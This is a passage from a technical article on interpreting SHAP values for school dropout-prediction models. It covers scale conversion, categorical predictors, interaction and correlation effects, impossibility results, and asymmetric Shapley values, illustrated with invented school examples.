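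An official will want percentage points, but you can't convert log-odds contributions into them one at a time. Suppose the base value is −2 (a probability of 12%) and two predictors contribute +1 and +2. The prediction is then 1 in log-odds, or 73%.

| Order | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| +1, then +2 | 12% to 27% (15 points) | 27% to 73% (46 points) |
| +2, then +1 | 12% to 50% (38 points) | 50% to 73% (23 points) |

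Adding the +1 contribution first raises the probability by 15 percentage points, while adding it after the +2 raises it by 23. As with an odds ratio, the change in probability depends on the starting risk.

The base value causes a similar problem. In an XGBoost model of the invented school, the base value (the model's average output) is −1.65 in log-odds, which converts to 16%. The average predicted risk is 20%, so it is wrong to label the 16% "average risk".

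There are two safer options. One is to exponentiate the contribution, since a contribution of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 whichever order the contributions are added in. This is accurate but brings back the difficulties of explaining odds. The other is to compute SHAP values on the probability scale, which the SHAP library offers only in the interventional mode.

The probability option gives approximate Shapley values. Lundberg and colleagues explain that there is no simple way to carry Shapley values exactly through a curved transformation such as the one from log-odds to probability. For each background student, the software instead divides the gap in probability among the predictors in proportion to their log-odds contributions. In the example above, with one background student at −2, the two predictors would get 20.4 and 40.8 percentage points. The exact Shapley values, found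 by averaging over the two orders, are 19.0 and 42.1. This error hardly matters for a school board, and the values still add up to the prediction.

The SHAP library can check that the base value and the SHAP values add up to the model's output, but currently only for the raw output. If an analyst compares the sum directly with the probability XGBoost predicts, correct values will look wrong. For a scikit-learn forest, the library returns one set of values for each outcome. If the analyst picks the set for "stays" instead of "drops out", every sign is reversed and the check still passes.

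### Categories split into columns

Many programs can't use a category such as a student's course directly, so analysts split it into yes/no columns. Each column gets its own SHAP value. Analysts often add these up to get one value for the course, but the sum can differ from the value the course would get as a single predictor.

Suppose a university teaches law, arts and science. The model gives law students who are often absent a 50% risk of dropping out and everyone else 10%. Two columns, "law" and "science", record the subject, and an arts student has "no" in both. The tree splits on science first, then law, then absence.

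We now compare an often absent law student with one background student, who takes science and attends regularly. The prediction rises from 10% to 50% only if all three values come from the law student. A hybrid with "yes" for both law and science, an impossible combination for a real student, still goes down the science branch and gets 10%. Each of the three columns therefore gets 13.3 of the 40 percentage points, so the two course columns together get 26.7. If course is a single predictor, course and absence get 20 points each.

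The gap shrinks when the background includes everyone. If the three courses are equally popular and half of the students on each are often absent, the course gets 21.1 points when its values are summed and 20 when it is treated as a single predictor. The difference can be larger with more categories and other ways of filling in unknown values. In simulated data, Amoukou and colleagues found that the sum often had the opposite sign to the correct value. In a model of census incomes with four categorical predictors, the two methods ranked the predictors differently for 10% of 5,000 people.

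The best fix is to treat a categorical variable's columns as one player, so that they always become known together. Amoukou and colleagues published a Python library that does this. Some tree programs, including CatBoost, also accept a categorical variable as a single predictor.

Some analysts avoid the extra columns by entering category codes as ordinary numbers, which is usually worse. *Model interpretability on private-safe oriented student dropout prediction* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses data in which courses are coded from 1 to 17, nationalities from 1 to 21 and fathers' occupations from 1 to 46. A tree can then group only occupations with adjacent codes. A SHAP chart might show that "high" values of father's occupation raise the risk, but "high" would refer only to the code numbers.

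### Reading the plots

A **waterfall plot** explains one prediction. It starts at the base value, adds one bar for each predictor and ends at the prediction. For the poor, often absent student, the absence bar runs from 20% to 35% and the poverty bar from 35% to 50%. Each bar is an average over both orders of adding the predictors, so the 35% in the middle is not the risk of any student or group. The average risk of often absent students, for example, is 30%. Readers should therefore look at the lengths of the bars and ignore the running total.

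A **beeswarm plot** shows SHAP values for a whole set of students, with one row per predictor and one dot per student in each row. A dot's horizontal position is the student's SHAP value for that predictor. The plot stacks dots that would overlap, so a row is thicker where many students have similar SHAP values. The color shows the predictor's value, usually from blue for low to red for high. If the red dots in the row for days absent are on the right, the model gives students with many absences a higher risk.

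The plot can show effects that are large but rare. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues plotted a model of deaths over 20 years among 9,932 Americans. Age mattered for almost everyone, while blood pressure had a large effect only for the minority with high readings. Many rows had long tails only to the right, so an extreme test result could raise a person's predicted risk much more than any result could lower it.

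A bar plot shows the mean absolute SHAP value of each predictor. It is the easiest plot to read but leaves out the most information. Suppose homelessness adds 25 points to a student's predicted risk and affects 4% of students, while living far from school adds 6 points and affects half. The two effects are additive.

| Predictor | SHAP value if yes | SHAP value if no | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
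| Homeless | +24 | −1 | 1.9 |
| Lives far from school | +3 | −3 | 3.0 |

The bar for distance is longer, although homelessness matters far more for the students it affects. A beeswarm plot would show a small cluster of dots at +24. An official deciding whom to help needs to know about that cluster and the direction of each effect, so a report should not use a bar plot alone.

The 1.90 for the registration hold's end date in the Moroccan pipeline was in log-odds, not percentage points of risk. Since *e* to the power 1.90 is 6.7, the date typically multiplied or divided a student's odds of dropping out by nearly seven.

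### SHAP values for logistic regression

SHAP values also work for logistic regression, where they have a simple link to the odds ratio. In a model without product terms, the log-odds are a sum with one term for each predictor. Learning a student's value for predictor *i* replaces the average of that term, β times the predictor's mean, with β times the student's own value. The change is the same whichever other predictors are already known, so every order gives the same credit. On the log-odds scale, the interventional SHAP value is therefore

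$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where the mean is taken over the background data. The base value is the model's log-odds for a student with the average value of every predictor. Lundberg and Lee give the same formula for linear models, but they print the base value as the intercept alone, which is correct only if the predictors' contributions at their means add up to zero.

Exponentiating the SHAP value gives the odds ratio raised to the power of the student's distance from the mean:

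$$e^{\phi_i} = OR_i^{\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)}$$

In UCLA's honors-class model, a student who scores ten points above the mean in math has a SHAP value of about 1.6. Exponentiating it gives 4.8, the factor by which ten extra points multiply the odds.

Holding a scholarship is a yes/no predictor. Its Portalegre odds ratio is 0.396, and the logarithm of that, −0.926, is its coefficient. If a quarter of the students hold a scholarship, each holder's SHAP value is −0.926 × 0.75 = −0.69, and everyone else's is −0.926 × −0.25 = +0.23. The difference between the two values is the coefficient, so an analyst can recover the odds ratio from the SHAP values of any holder and any non-holder.

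Students without scholarships get a positive value because they are compared with the average across all students, a quarter of whom hold scholarships. If the university gave scholarships to 90% of its students and the coefficient stayed the same, the SHAP values would be −0.09 for holders and +0.83 for the others. The odds ratio would still be 0.396, but the mean absolute SHAP value would fall from 0.35 to 0.17 because fewer students would differ from the typical case. This is one reason why rankings by SHAP value and by odds ratio can disagree.

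## What SHAP values hide when predictors interact

In a logistic regression without product terms, two students with the same attendance always get the same SHAP value for attendance, but in a tree ensemble they may not. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows that when two predictors interact in a decision tree, the SHAP value of one also depends on the value of the other. In the invented school, frequent absence has a SHAP value of +15 points for a poor student and +5 for a better-off one, but neither number is the difference that absence makes to the student's predicted risk.

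### How SHAP values split a joint effect

To find that difference, an analyst can reverse a student's attendance in the record, leave poverty alone and run the model again.

| Student | Predicted risk | SHAP value, absence | SHAP value, poverty | Predicted risk with attendance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often absent and poor | 50% | +15 | +15 | 10% |
| Often absent only | 10% | +5 | −15 | 10% |
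| Poor only | 10% | −15 | +5 | 50% |
| Neither | 10% | −5 | −5 | 10% |

The student who is often absent but not poor has the most misleading SHAP values. If absence is considered first, it raises the average prediction from 20% to 30%, and learning that the student is not poor then lowers it to 10%. If poverty is considered first, the prediction drops to 10% and absence adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives SHAP values of +5 points for absence and −15 for not being poor. A counselor could take the +5 as a reason to work on this student's attendance, but the model predicts a 10% risk whether or not the student is often absent.

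For the student who is both absent and poor, the SHAP values understate how much the predicted risk would fall if either factor changed. Changing attendance alone lowers the predicted risk by 40 points, and so does changing poverty alone. The two SHAP values can't both be 40, because they must add up to the 30 points by which the student's predicted risk exceeds the average.

*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) gives the general rule. Any prediction is the sum of the base value, each predictor's own effect, and a joint effect for each group of predictors that interact. A predictor's SHAP value is its own effect plus an equal share of every joint effect it takes part in (half for a pair, a third for a group of three). For the absent and poor student, each predictor's own effect is +10 and the joint effect is also +10, so each SHAP value is 10 + 5 = 15.

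Splitting a joint effect equally is a reasonable convention, but other methods divide it differently. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) notes that when a model contains interactions, no single additive explanation can describe it perfectly. It cites simulated genetic data in which importance measures, including SHAP, found the genes with the largest individual effects but disagreed about the genes that mattered through interactions.

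### When SHAP values cancel out

SHAP values can also be zero for predictors that affect the model's prediction. Suppose a school runs a mentoring program and an evening tutoring program. A quarter of its students are in both, a quarter in neither, a quarter only in mentoring and a quarter only in tutoring. A model predicts a 50% risk of dropout for students in neither program, 20% for students in one and 30% for students in both, perhaps because two programs take up too much of their time. The average prediction is also 30%, so for a student in both programs, each program has a SHAP value of zero.

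For a student in both programs, accounting for the mentoring first lowers the average prediction from 30% to 25%, and then accounting for the tutoring raises it back to 30%. The changes are the same if the tutoring comes first. Each program therefore contributes −5 points in one order and +5 in the other, so both SHAP values are zero and the student's waterfall plot would have no visible bars. Yet leaving just one program would lower the predicted risk by 10 points, and leaving both would raise it by 20.

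Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, call this a cancelling effect. It happens because learning a predictor's value can move the average prediction up or down, depending on what is already known, and these movements can offset each other. The effect can occur even when predictors are independent and the calculations are exact, so better software or cleaner data would not remove it.

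Their main complaint is that a predictor can get credit for a prediction it does not affect, as absence does for the better-off student. When poverty is unknown, the average prediction includes poor students, for whom absence does matter. The credit therefore depends on the share of poor students, even though the model treats better-off students the same way whatever that share is. If 90% of the school's students were poor, with absence still equally common in both groups, the better-off student would get +9 for absence instead of +5. If 10% were poor, the value would be +1.

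Amoukou and Brunel propose a replacement called R-LOCO. The analyst refits the model without each predictor in turn, measures how much worse it predicts each student's outcome, and groups students for whom the same predictors matter. Each student then gets their group's average scores. Leaving absence out of the invented school's model doesn't make it less accurate for better-off students, so absence would score zero for them. However, the scores don't show whether a predictor raises or lowers the risk, and a model with 30 predictors would need 30 more fits.

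### The impossibility theorem

These examples raise the question of what a reader can safely infer from a SHAP value. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that in some settings the answer is nothing. They imagine a person who sees a predictor's SHAP value for one case and has to decide whether the model has some property, such as whether its prediction would rise if the predictor rose slightly. The theorem has three conditions:

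- The explanation method is complete, which is another name for local accuracy, and linear. SHAP is both.
- The predictors are continuous, like hours or test scores.
- The model could be any member of a fairly rich class, one that can represent functions made of straight pieces joined at bends. Neural networks easily qualify.

"No better than random guessing" refers here to sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the chance that a person spots the property in a model that has it, and specificity is the chance that they correctly rule it out in a model that lacks it, both in the worst case. Under the theorem, the two cannot total more than 100%, however the person reads the SHAP value. Guessing already reaches that total. For example, someone who ignores the explanation and answers "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%.

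For example, two models predict dropout using only weekly hours of paid work, and equal numbers of students work 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 hours.

| Hours of paid work | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in model A | 5% | 10% | 25% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Risk in model B | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A student who works 10 hours has a predicted risk of 25% and a SHAP value of +5 in both models. If the student cut back to 5 hours, the predicted risk would fall to 10% in model A and rise to 30% in model B. Each model has only one predictor, so a curved effect can cause this problem without any interaction. A plot of SHAP values for all the students would show the difference between the models, but a student who receives only their own explanation can't see it.

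Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three tasks: describing how a prediction responds to small changes in a predictor, finding which change would improve someone's prediction (recourse), and detecting whether a model relies on a spurious predictor, one that should be irrelevant. All three come up in schools, for instance when a parent asks what would lower a child's score. The theorem describes the worst case, so SHAP values may often do better than guessing, but a reader with no other information can't tell when they do.

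### How far the theorem applies to tree ensembles

The theorem does not carry over directly to random forests and XGBoost. Their predictions change in steps rather than along sloping lines, and many school predictors are yes/no variables. The paper's experiments used only neural networks, trained on five tabular and three image datasets.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other cases that the prediction alone does not. They prove that interventional SHAP values are never informative for trees of unlimited depth. These values depend only on the model's average prediction and its predictions for cases that share at least one predictor value with the student whose prediction is being explained. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite set of other cases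 in tiny leaves and predict anything for them without changing the student's SHAP values. The result holds even if the reader sees explanations for many students.

SHAP values become informative if the trees have a maximum depth, but this guarantee is weak even for XGBoost, whose trees analysts normally limit to a few levels. The proof relies on having more cases than the number of leaves possible in a single tree equivalent to the whole model. The 200 six-level trees of the largest Portalegre model are equivalent to one tree of up to 1,200 levels, which could have 2^1,200 leaves, far more than the number of students in the world. Random forests often have much deeper trees.

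These proofs also assume continuous predictors, which a tree can split arbitrarily finely. The invented school has only four kinds of student, so there are no cases between them where its model could behave strangely. A model with a few coarse predictors and shallow trees is therefore much safer to explain with SHAP values than a deep forest with dozens of test scores.

A defender of SHAP could fairly reply that the theorems test it for something it isn't meant to measure. A SHAP value is a share of the gap between one prediction and the average. In the mentoring example that gap is zero, so both programs correctly get a value of zero. Günther and colleagues themselves regard such explanations as useful for exploring data and finding errors. Such an explanation revealed the doubtful registration hold date in the Moroccan pipeline.

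The reply is weaker when the reader is an official or a parent, who usually wants to know what the model would predict if something were different. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that Shapley values are not a natural answer to what people want from an explanation. Even with an accurate caption such as "share of the gap from the average", readers may still treat +15 as the number of points that better attendance would save.

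### Testing whether interactions matter

Enouen and Liu prove that we can answer every question about a model from its SHAP values only if the model contains no interactions. As a practical test, they suggest fitting a generalized additive model (GAM) to the same data. A GAM adds up one curve for each predictor, so it allows curved effects but no interactions. If the GAM predicts as accurately as the tree ensemble, SHAP values are generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it is clearly less accurate, the SHAP values may be hiding interactions.

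At Portalegre, XGBoost was barely more accurate than penalized logistic regression, which is simpler than a GAM, so interactions seem to add little to the predictions overall. In the Moroccan data, XGBoost raised far fewer false alarms than logistic regression, and an analyst should fit a GAM to see how much of that difference comes from curved effects.

However, overall accuracy may not reveal an interaction. Without a product term, a logistic regression for the invented school gets every group's risk wrong by six points, yet its AUC is 0.73, the same as the correct model's. The two models rank students who are both absent and poor highest, and the order of the other groups doesn't affect the AUC because their actual risks are equal. Comparing the two models' predictions group by group is safer.

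A dependence plot is another quick check for interactions. It has one dot for each student, with the predictor's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Without interactions, students with the same value of the predictor have the same SHAP value. In the invented school, the often absent students have SHAP values of +5 or +15, and the others have −5 or −15. That vertical spread is a sign of an interaction, and coloring the dots by poverty shows that poverty is the other predictor involved.

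### SHAP interaction values

Lundberg and colleagues extended SHAP to report joint effects separately. For predictors *i* and *j*, with the same notation as in Shapley's formula, the SHAP interaction value is

$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{2\,(n-1)!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is how much more *i* adds to the prediction when *j* is already known than when it is not. The 2 in the denominator splits the joint effect equally between the two predictors. Subtracting all of a predictor's interaction values from its SHAP value leaves its main effect, the effect it has on its own.

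The invented school example has only two predictors, so *S* is empty and the fraction is one half. For the absent and poor student, the bracket is 50 − 30 − 30 + 20 = 10, so the interaction value is 5 and each main effect is 15 − 5 = 10. For the student who is absent but not poor, the bracket is 10 − 30 − 10 + 20 = −10, so the interaction value is −5 and the main effects are +10 for absence and −10 for not being poor.

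| Student | Main effect, absence | Main effect, poverty | Joint effect (both halves) | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often absent and poor | +10 | +10 | +10 | 50% |
| Often absent only | +10 | −10 | −10 | 10% |
| Poor only | −10 | +10 | −10 | 10% |
| Neither | −10 | −10 | +10 | 10% |

The values in each row, added to the base value of 20%, give the predicted risk. In the mentoring example, the student in both programs has a main effect of −5 for each program and a joint effect of +10. The ordinary SHAP values for both programs were zero, so they showed none of these effects.

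Interaction values are still hard to read. The better-off student who is often absent has a main effect of +10 for absence, although absence makes no difference to this student's predicted risk. To see that from the interaction values, a reader has to compare the two better-off students. The main effect of absence is 20 points higher for the often absent one and the joint effect is 20 points lower, so the two cancel out. Among poor students, both effects are 20 points higher for the often absent student, so absence raises the predicted risk by 40 points. Few officials would do this arithmetic, and the column of predicted risks makes it unnecessary.

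Interaction values are more useful to the analyst, who can use them to find pairs of predictors that need a closer look. A model with 30 predictors has 435 pairs, which the analyst can rank by the average size of their interaction values. The extra computing is modest, because the software runs TreeSHAP twice for each predictor, once treating it as known and once as unknown. This takes about 14 million steps per student for the largest Portalegre model. Interaction values for pairs still hide interactions among three or more predictors, just as ordinary SHAP values hide interactions between pairs.

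### Finding product terms with a random forest

An analyst who finds a strong interaction can add it to a logistic regression as a product term. Levy and O’Malley (2020), in *Don’t dismiss logistic regression*, automated this in a program called InteractionTransformer:

1. Fit a random forest to the training data.
2. Calculate the SHAP interaction values and add them up over all cases to rank the pairs of predictors.
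3. Add the highest-ranked pairs to a logistic regression as product terms.
4. Fit the logistic regression and read its odds ratios in the usual way.

On 556 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning data, random forests had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for plain logistic regression. On the 277 of these datasets used to test the hybrid, which had 5 to 110 predictors and 50 to 2,500 cases each, the corresponding averages were 0.86 and 0.78.

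The hybrid improved on plain logistic regression most where the forest did, but it recovered only a small part of the forest's lead. The hybrid's gain grew by about 0.026 for every 0.10 increase in the forest's lead, which implies an average gain of roughly 0.01, compared with the forest's lead of 0.077. Much of the rest probably comes from curved effects, which product terms don't capture. The hybrid still beat the forest on 61 of the 277 datasets.

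In a medical dataset on genes that affect a disease mainly in combination, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, while the forest reached 0.80 and the hybrid 0.85. In another dataset, on diabetes, logistic regression and the forest both had an AUC of 0.83, and adding product terms changed nothing. Portalegre could expect a result closer to the one for diabetes.

The hybrid mixes two scales, because scikit-learn's random forests predict probabilities while a product term in the logistic regression measures interaction in log-odds. In the invented South district, frequent absence adds 10 percentage points to the risk of both poor and better-off students. A forest would show no interaction there, although the logistic regression needs a product term to fit the four risks. In North, the forest would lead to adding a product term whose true coefficient is zero.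 Using XGBoost's log-odds output to search for interacting pairs would avoid this mismatch.

If an analyst searches 435 pairs of predictors and then tests the strongest ones on the same students, the confidence intervals will be too narrow. The analyst can guard against this by using half of the students to choose the product terms and the other half to estimate them.

### What to show policy-makers instead

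Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then answering it by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. Reversing attendance in the invented school's records was one such test. Testing each of 30 predictors for each of 100 flagged students takes 3,000 predictions, which a tree ensemble can make almost instantly.

*Risk estimation using probability machines* uses the same approach to estimate effects from a random forest. In data simulated from a logistic regression model, the forest estimated the effects, including interactions, almost as precisely as a correctly specified logistic regression. The analyst does not need to know beforehand which predictors interact.

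For a whole school or district, a table of predicted risks by subgroup is usually enough. The analyst can use SHAP interaction values to choose a pair of predictors, then list the number of students, the average predicted risk and the actual dropout rate for each combination of their values. The table should include confidence intervals for small groups or leave those groups out. If 10 of the 20 students in a group dropped out, the 95% interval for the dropout rate would run from about 28% to 72%.

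For a numeric predictor such as days absent, a line chart can show the predicted risk at 0, 5, 10 and 20 days, with separate lines for poor and better-off students. A single average line would show a moderate rise for everyone, even though only one group's risk changes.

For the invented school, two sentences could replace the SHAP chart in the report to the board: "Among students in poverty, the model predicts that 50 in 100 of those who are often absent will drop out, compared with 10 in 100 of those who attend regularly. Among other students, it predicts that 10 in 100 will drop out, whether or not they are often absent."

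## What SHAP values do with correlated predictors

In the invented school, absence and poverty were uncorrelated, so interventional and conditional SHAP gave the same values. Predictors in real school records are often correlated, and the two versions can then attribute the same student's risk to different predictors.

In a logistic regression, correlation between predictors at least widens the confidence intervals, so the reader can see that the estimates are less certain. A SHAP chart usually has no intervals to show this.

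### Two ways to fill in an unknown predictor

Shapley's formula needs a payoff for every group *S* of known predictors. Conditional SHAP averages the model's predictions over students who share the known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Interventional SHAP averages the predictions for hybrid students, who combine the known values of the student being explained with a background student's values for everything else:

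$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\right]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the student being explained, *X* is a randomly chosen student and $\bar{S}$ is the group of unknown predictors. Some papers call the first version "observational" or "on-manifold" and the second "marginal" or "off-manifold".

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the first formula but proposed estimating them with the second. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) write in *shapr* that almost all software for Shapley values still computes only the interventional version.

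### Family income and school poverty band

Suppose that half of the students in a district have low incomes, and that all of these students, and no others, attend schools in the high-poverty band. A model does not use the band, but adds 20 percentage points to the predicted risk of dropout for low income, so it predicts 30% for low-income students and 10% for the others.

For a low-income student, the payoffs are:

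| Known about the student | Average prediction, interventional | Average prediction, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| Low income | 30% | 30% |
| High-poverty band | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

The two versions differ only in the third row. Conditional SHAP averages over students in the high-poverty band, who all have low incomes. Interventional SHAP assigns every student to the high-poverty band but keeps their incomes unchanged. The model doesn't use the band, so the average stays at 20%.

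Interventional SHAP therefore credits income with 10 points and the band with 0. In conditional SHAP, whichever predictor comes first adds 10 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 5. (The credits add up to 10, not 20, because SHAP values count from the average.)

The software could have split on the band instead. Both splits fit the training data equally well, so the choice could depend on the order of the columns in the file.

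| Model | Version of SHAP | Income | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses income only | Interventional | +10 | 0 |
| Uses income only | Conditional | +5 | +5 |
| Uses band only | Interventional | 0 | +10 |
| Uses band only | Conditional | +5 | +5 |

The two models make the same prediction for every real student, so no test on new students from this district could distinguish them. Their predictions differ only for combinations of predictors that no real student has, such as low income in the low-poverty band, and interventional SHAP uses those predictions. A minister might therefore spend money on families after seeing the first model's chart, but on schools after seeing the second's.

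Real predictors are seldom identical, so conditional credit usually moves only part of the way toward an equal split. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines a linear model with coefficients of 1, 2 and 3, in a case where every predictor is one unit above its mean. If the last two predictors are uncorrelated, their credits are 2 and 3 in both versions. If their correlation is 0.92, as it was between the two semesters' counts of passed courses at Portalegre, their conditional credits work out to 2.46 and 2.54.

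### True to the model or true to the data

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends the interventional version on causal grounds. A model computes its output from its inputs, so the inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relationships between the things they measure. To learn what one input does, we should therefore set it to a value and leave the others unchanged. Conditional SHAP instead takes into account that a student with one value probably has certain others as well, so it can credit a predictor that the model never uses. The 5 points for the band are therefore not proof that the model uses it.

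Chen and colleagues call this being "true to the model." To illustrate it, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on a large set of loans from the lending site LendingClub, and ranked each applicant's predictors by interventional and by conditional SHAP values. They then reset the top-ranked predictors to their averages one at a time, up to ten. The applicants' predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a logistic regression the interventional value is exactly the change from resetting a predictor to its mean. But it shows that a conditional ranking can lead an applicant to change something that makes no difference to the lender's decision.

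The case for conditional SHAP is strongest when the particular model doesn't matter much. Chen and colleagues took data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, chosen at random. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to pick one predictor from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP did, because it gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped in favor of a near-duplicate. Likewise, the district's data can't separate income from band, so splitting the credit equally describes the data better than giving it all to whichever one the software happened to pick.

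However, there was a faster way to spread credit among correlated predictors. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight among them, interventional SHAP did about as well as conditional SHAP had done with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. A random forest may have a similar advantage, because each split can choose only from a random subset of predictors, so different splits can use different near-duplicates.

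Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, defend conditional SHAP more generally. They simulated data with known distributions so they could calculate the true values. In one test with ten skewed, correlated predictors and an XGBoost model, their best method had an average error of 0.199, compared with 1.182 for the usual interventional software and 1.181 for TreeSHAP's path-dependent mode.

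Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations, which favored the interventional version. Both results can be right, because they measured error against different targets. Aas and colleagues took the conditional values as the truth, while Janzing and colleagues took the coefficient times the distance from the mean, which is the interventional formula. These experiments can show how well a program estimates one version, but not which version to use.

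Conditional SHAP might also help to find proxies, which are predictors that stand in for something the model is supposed to ignore. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of death within five years to 25,535 Americans, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with the other predictors. A district that removed family income from its model could use this method to check whether income was still affecting predictions through the poverty band. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, suggests training a second model to predict a student's group from the SHAP values alone. In the band-only model, every low-income student has +10 for the band and everyone else has −10, so the second model would predict income perfectly, even from interventional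 values.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". One of their objections to the conditional version is that the credits depend on which predictors the analyst decides to explain, even if the model's predictions stay the same. In the invented school, a student who is poor and often absent gets +15 for absence and +15 for poverty. Suppose the records also contain a free-meals flag that always matches poverty. If the analyst explains all three predictors, conditional SHAP gives absence 16.7 points and poverty and the flag 6.7 each. Absence now appears two and a half times as important as poverty, and poverty and the flag together get 13.3, less than the 15 poverty got before.

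For schools, the choice should depend on who is asking. An auditor checking how the model uses a student's record needs the interventional version, as does a parent contesting a score. A research office studying which circumstances go with high predicted risk would do better to use the conditional version or group the correlated predictors. The report should name the version used.

### Impossible students

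The objection to interventional SHAP values is that they rely on predictions for students who can't exist. Suppose 30% of a university's students passed no courses. To explain the predicted risk of a student with high grades, the software keeps the grades and takes the number of passed courses from the background data. As a result, 30% of the combinations it gives the model pair high grades with no passed courses.

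A tree returns a prediction for this student anyway. If its first split is on passed courses, it groups the hybrid with the students who failed everything and predicts a risk of perhaps 80%. If the first split is on grades, it groups the hybrid with the good students and predicts perhaps 10%. The training data contain no such student, so they don't favor either prediction, but the SHAP values still include these predictions in their averages. Statisticians call prediction outside the range of the data extrapolation. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives the example, from census records, of a person who has never married but whose relationship is "husband".

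Analysts sometimes create this problem themselves by adding a predictor that is the product of two others, a case Kumar and colleagues describe. The logistic regression for the invented school includes absence times poverty, and its separate coefficients for absence and poverty are both zero. If the software treats the product as a third predictor, the SHAP values for a poor and often absent student are 0 for absence, 0 for poverty and +1.65 in log-odds for the product. The hybrids used to calculate these values include students who are absent and poor but whose product is 0. The analyst can avoid this by having the software calculate the product inside the model, so that only absence and poverty count as predictors.

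A dishonest supplier could exploit extrapolation to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who built models that discriminated against a protected group in real cases but behaved differently on the artificial cases that SHAP software uses, which made the explanations look fair. A ministry that buys a model should therefore compare its predictions for real students across groups instead of relying on the supplier's SHAP charts.

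An explanation that depends on impossible students is hard to defend to a real student's parents. Janzing and colleagues could answer that a program's response to an unlikely input is still a fact about the program, which is true, and an engineer might want to know it. An analyst can at least check how common impossible students are by taking the most strongly correlated pairs of predictors and counting the hybrids whose combination of values is not close to that of any student in the records.

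### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye and colleagues propose a third option. Shapley's symmetry axiom gives equal credit to two predictors that carry the same information, even if one of them causes the other. Their asymmetric Shapley values drop this axiom and keep the rest:

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\left[v(\text{predictors up to and including } i) - v(\text{predictors before } i)\right]$$

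The sum runs over the orders π in which the predictors could become known, and *w* gives each order a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. To credit root causes, the analyst gives weight only to orders in which causes come before their effects. To credit immediate causes, the analyst gives weight only to orders in which effects come before their causes. The analyst doesn't need a complete causal diagram, because predictors with no known order can still appear in any order. The formula uses the conditional payoffs.

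In the district, family income influences which school a student attends, so income comes first. Income then gets all 10 points and the band gets 0, whichever of the two the model uses.

The method is more interesting when one predictor only partly determines another. In the invented school where poverty leads to absence and absence leads to dropout, 60% of poor students and 20% of the others are often absent. Often absent students have a 40% risk and the rest have 10%. Suppose half of the students are poor and the model uses only absence. The average risk is 22%, and a poor, often absent student's remaining 18 points divide as follows:

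| Version | Absence | Poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +18 | 0 |
| Conditional | +15 | +3 |
| Asymmetric, poverty first | +12 | +6 |

The interventional row matches the direct effect of poverty, which is zero in this school. The last row assigns poverty the whole difference between the average risk of poor students, 28%, and the average risk of all students.

Frye and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before all other predictors, including education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model uses.

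van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, use asymmetric values in medicine. They study 845 patients with colorectal cancer, of whom 253 had a relapse or died. Adding gene data to a model that already includes the stage of the disease often improves predictions only a little, which can make genes seem irrelevant. But genes may affect survival partly through the stage, so the researchers put genes before stage and treat all the genes as one player. In a small simulation, this raised the importance of the genes from half that of another predictor to twice as much. Grades have much the same role in education as disease stage does here. Family background may seem to add little once a model has a student's grades, although it may have helped to shape them.

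Imposing an order on the predictors requires conditional SHAP values, because if a model adds up its predictors' effects, a predictor's interventional credit is the same in every order. Leaving out some orders then changes nothing.

The main drawback of asymmetric values is that the credits depend heavily on the order the analyst assumes for the predictors. An analyst who put the poverty band before income would give the band all 10 points, and no one could tell from the district's data which order was right. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation. The caption of any chart that shows asymmetric values should therefore give the order and the reason for it.

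### How rankings change from model to model

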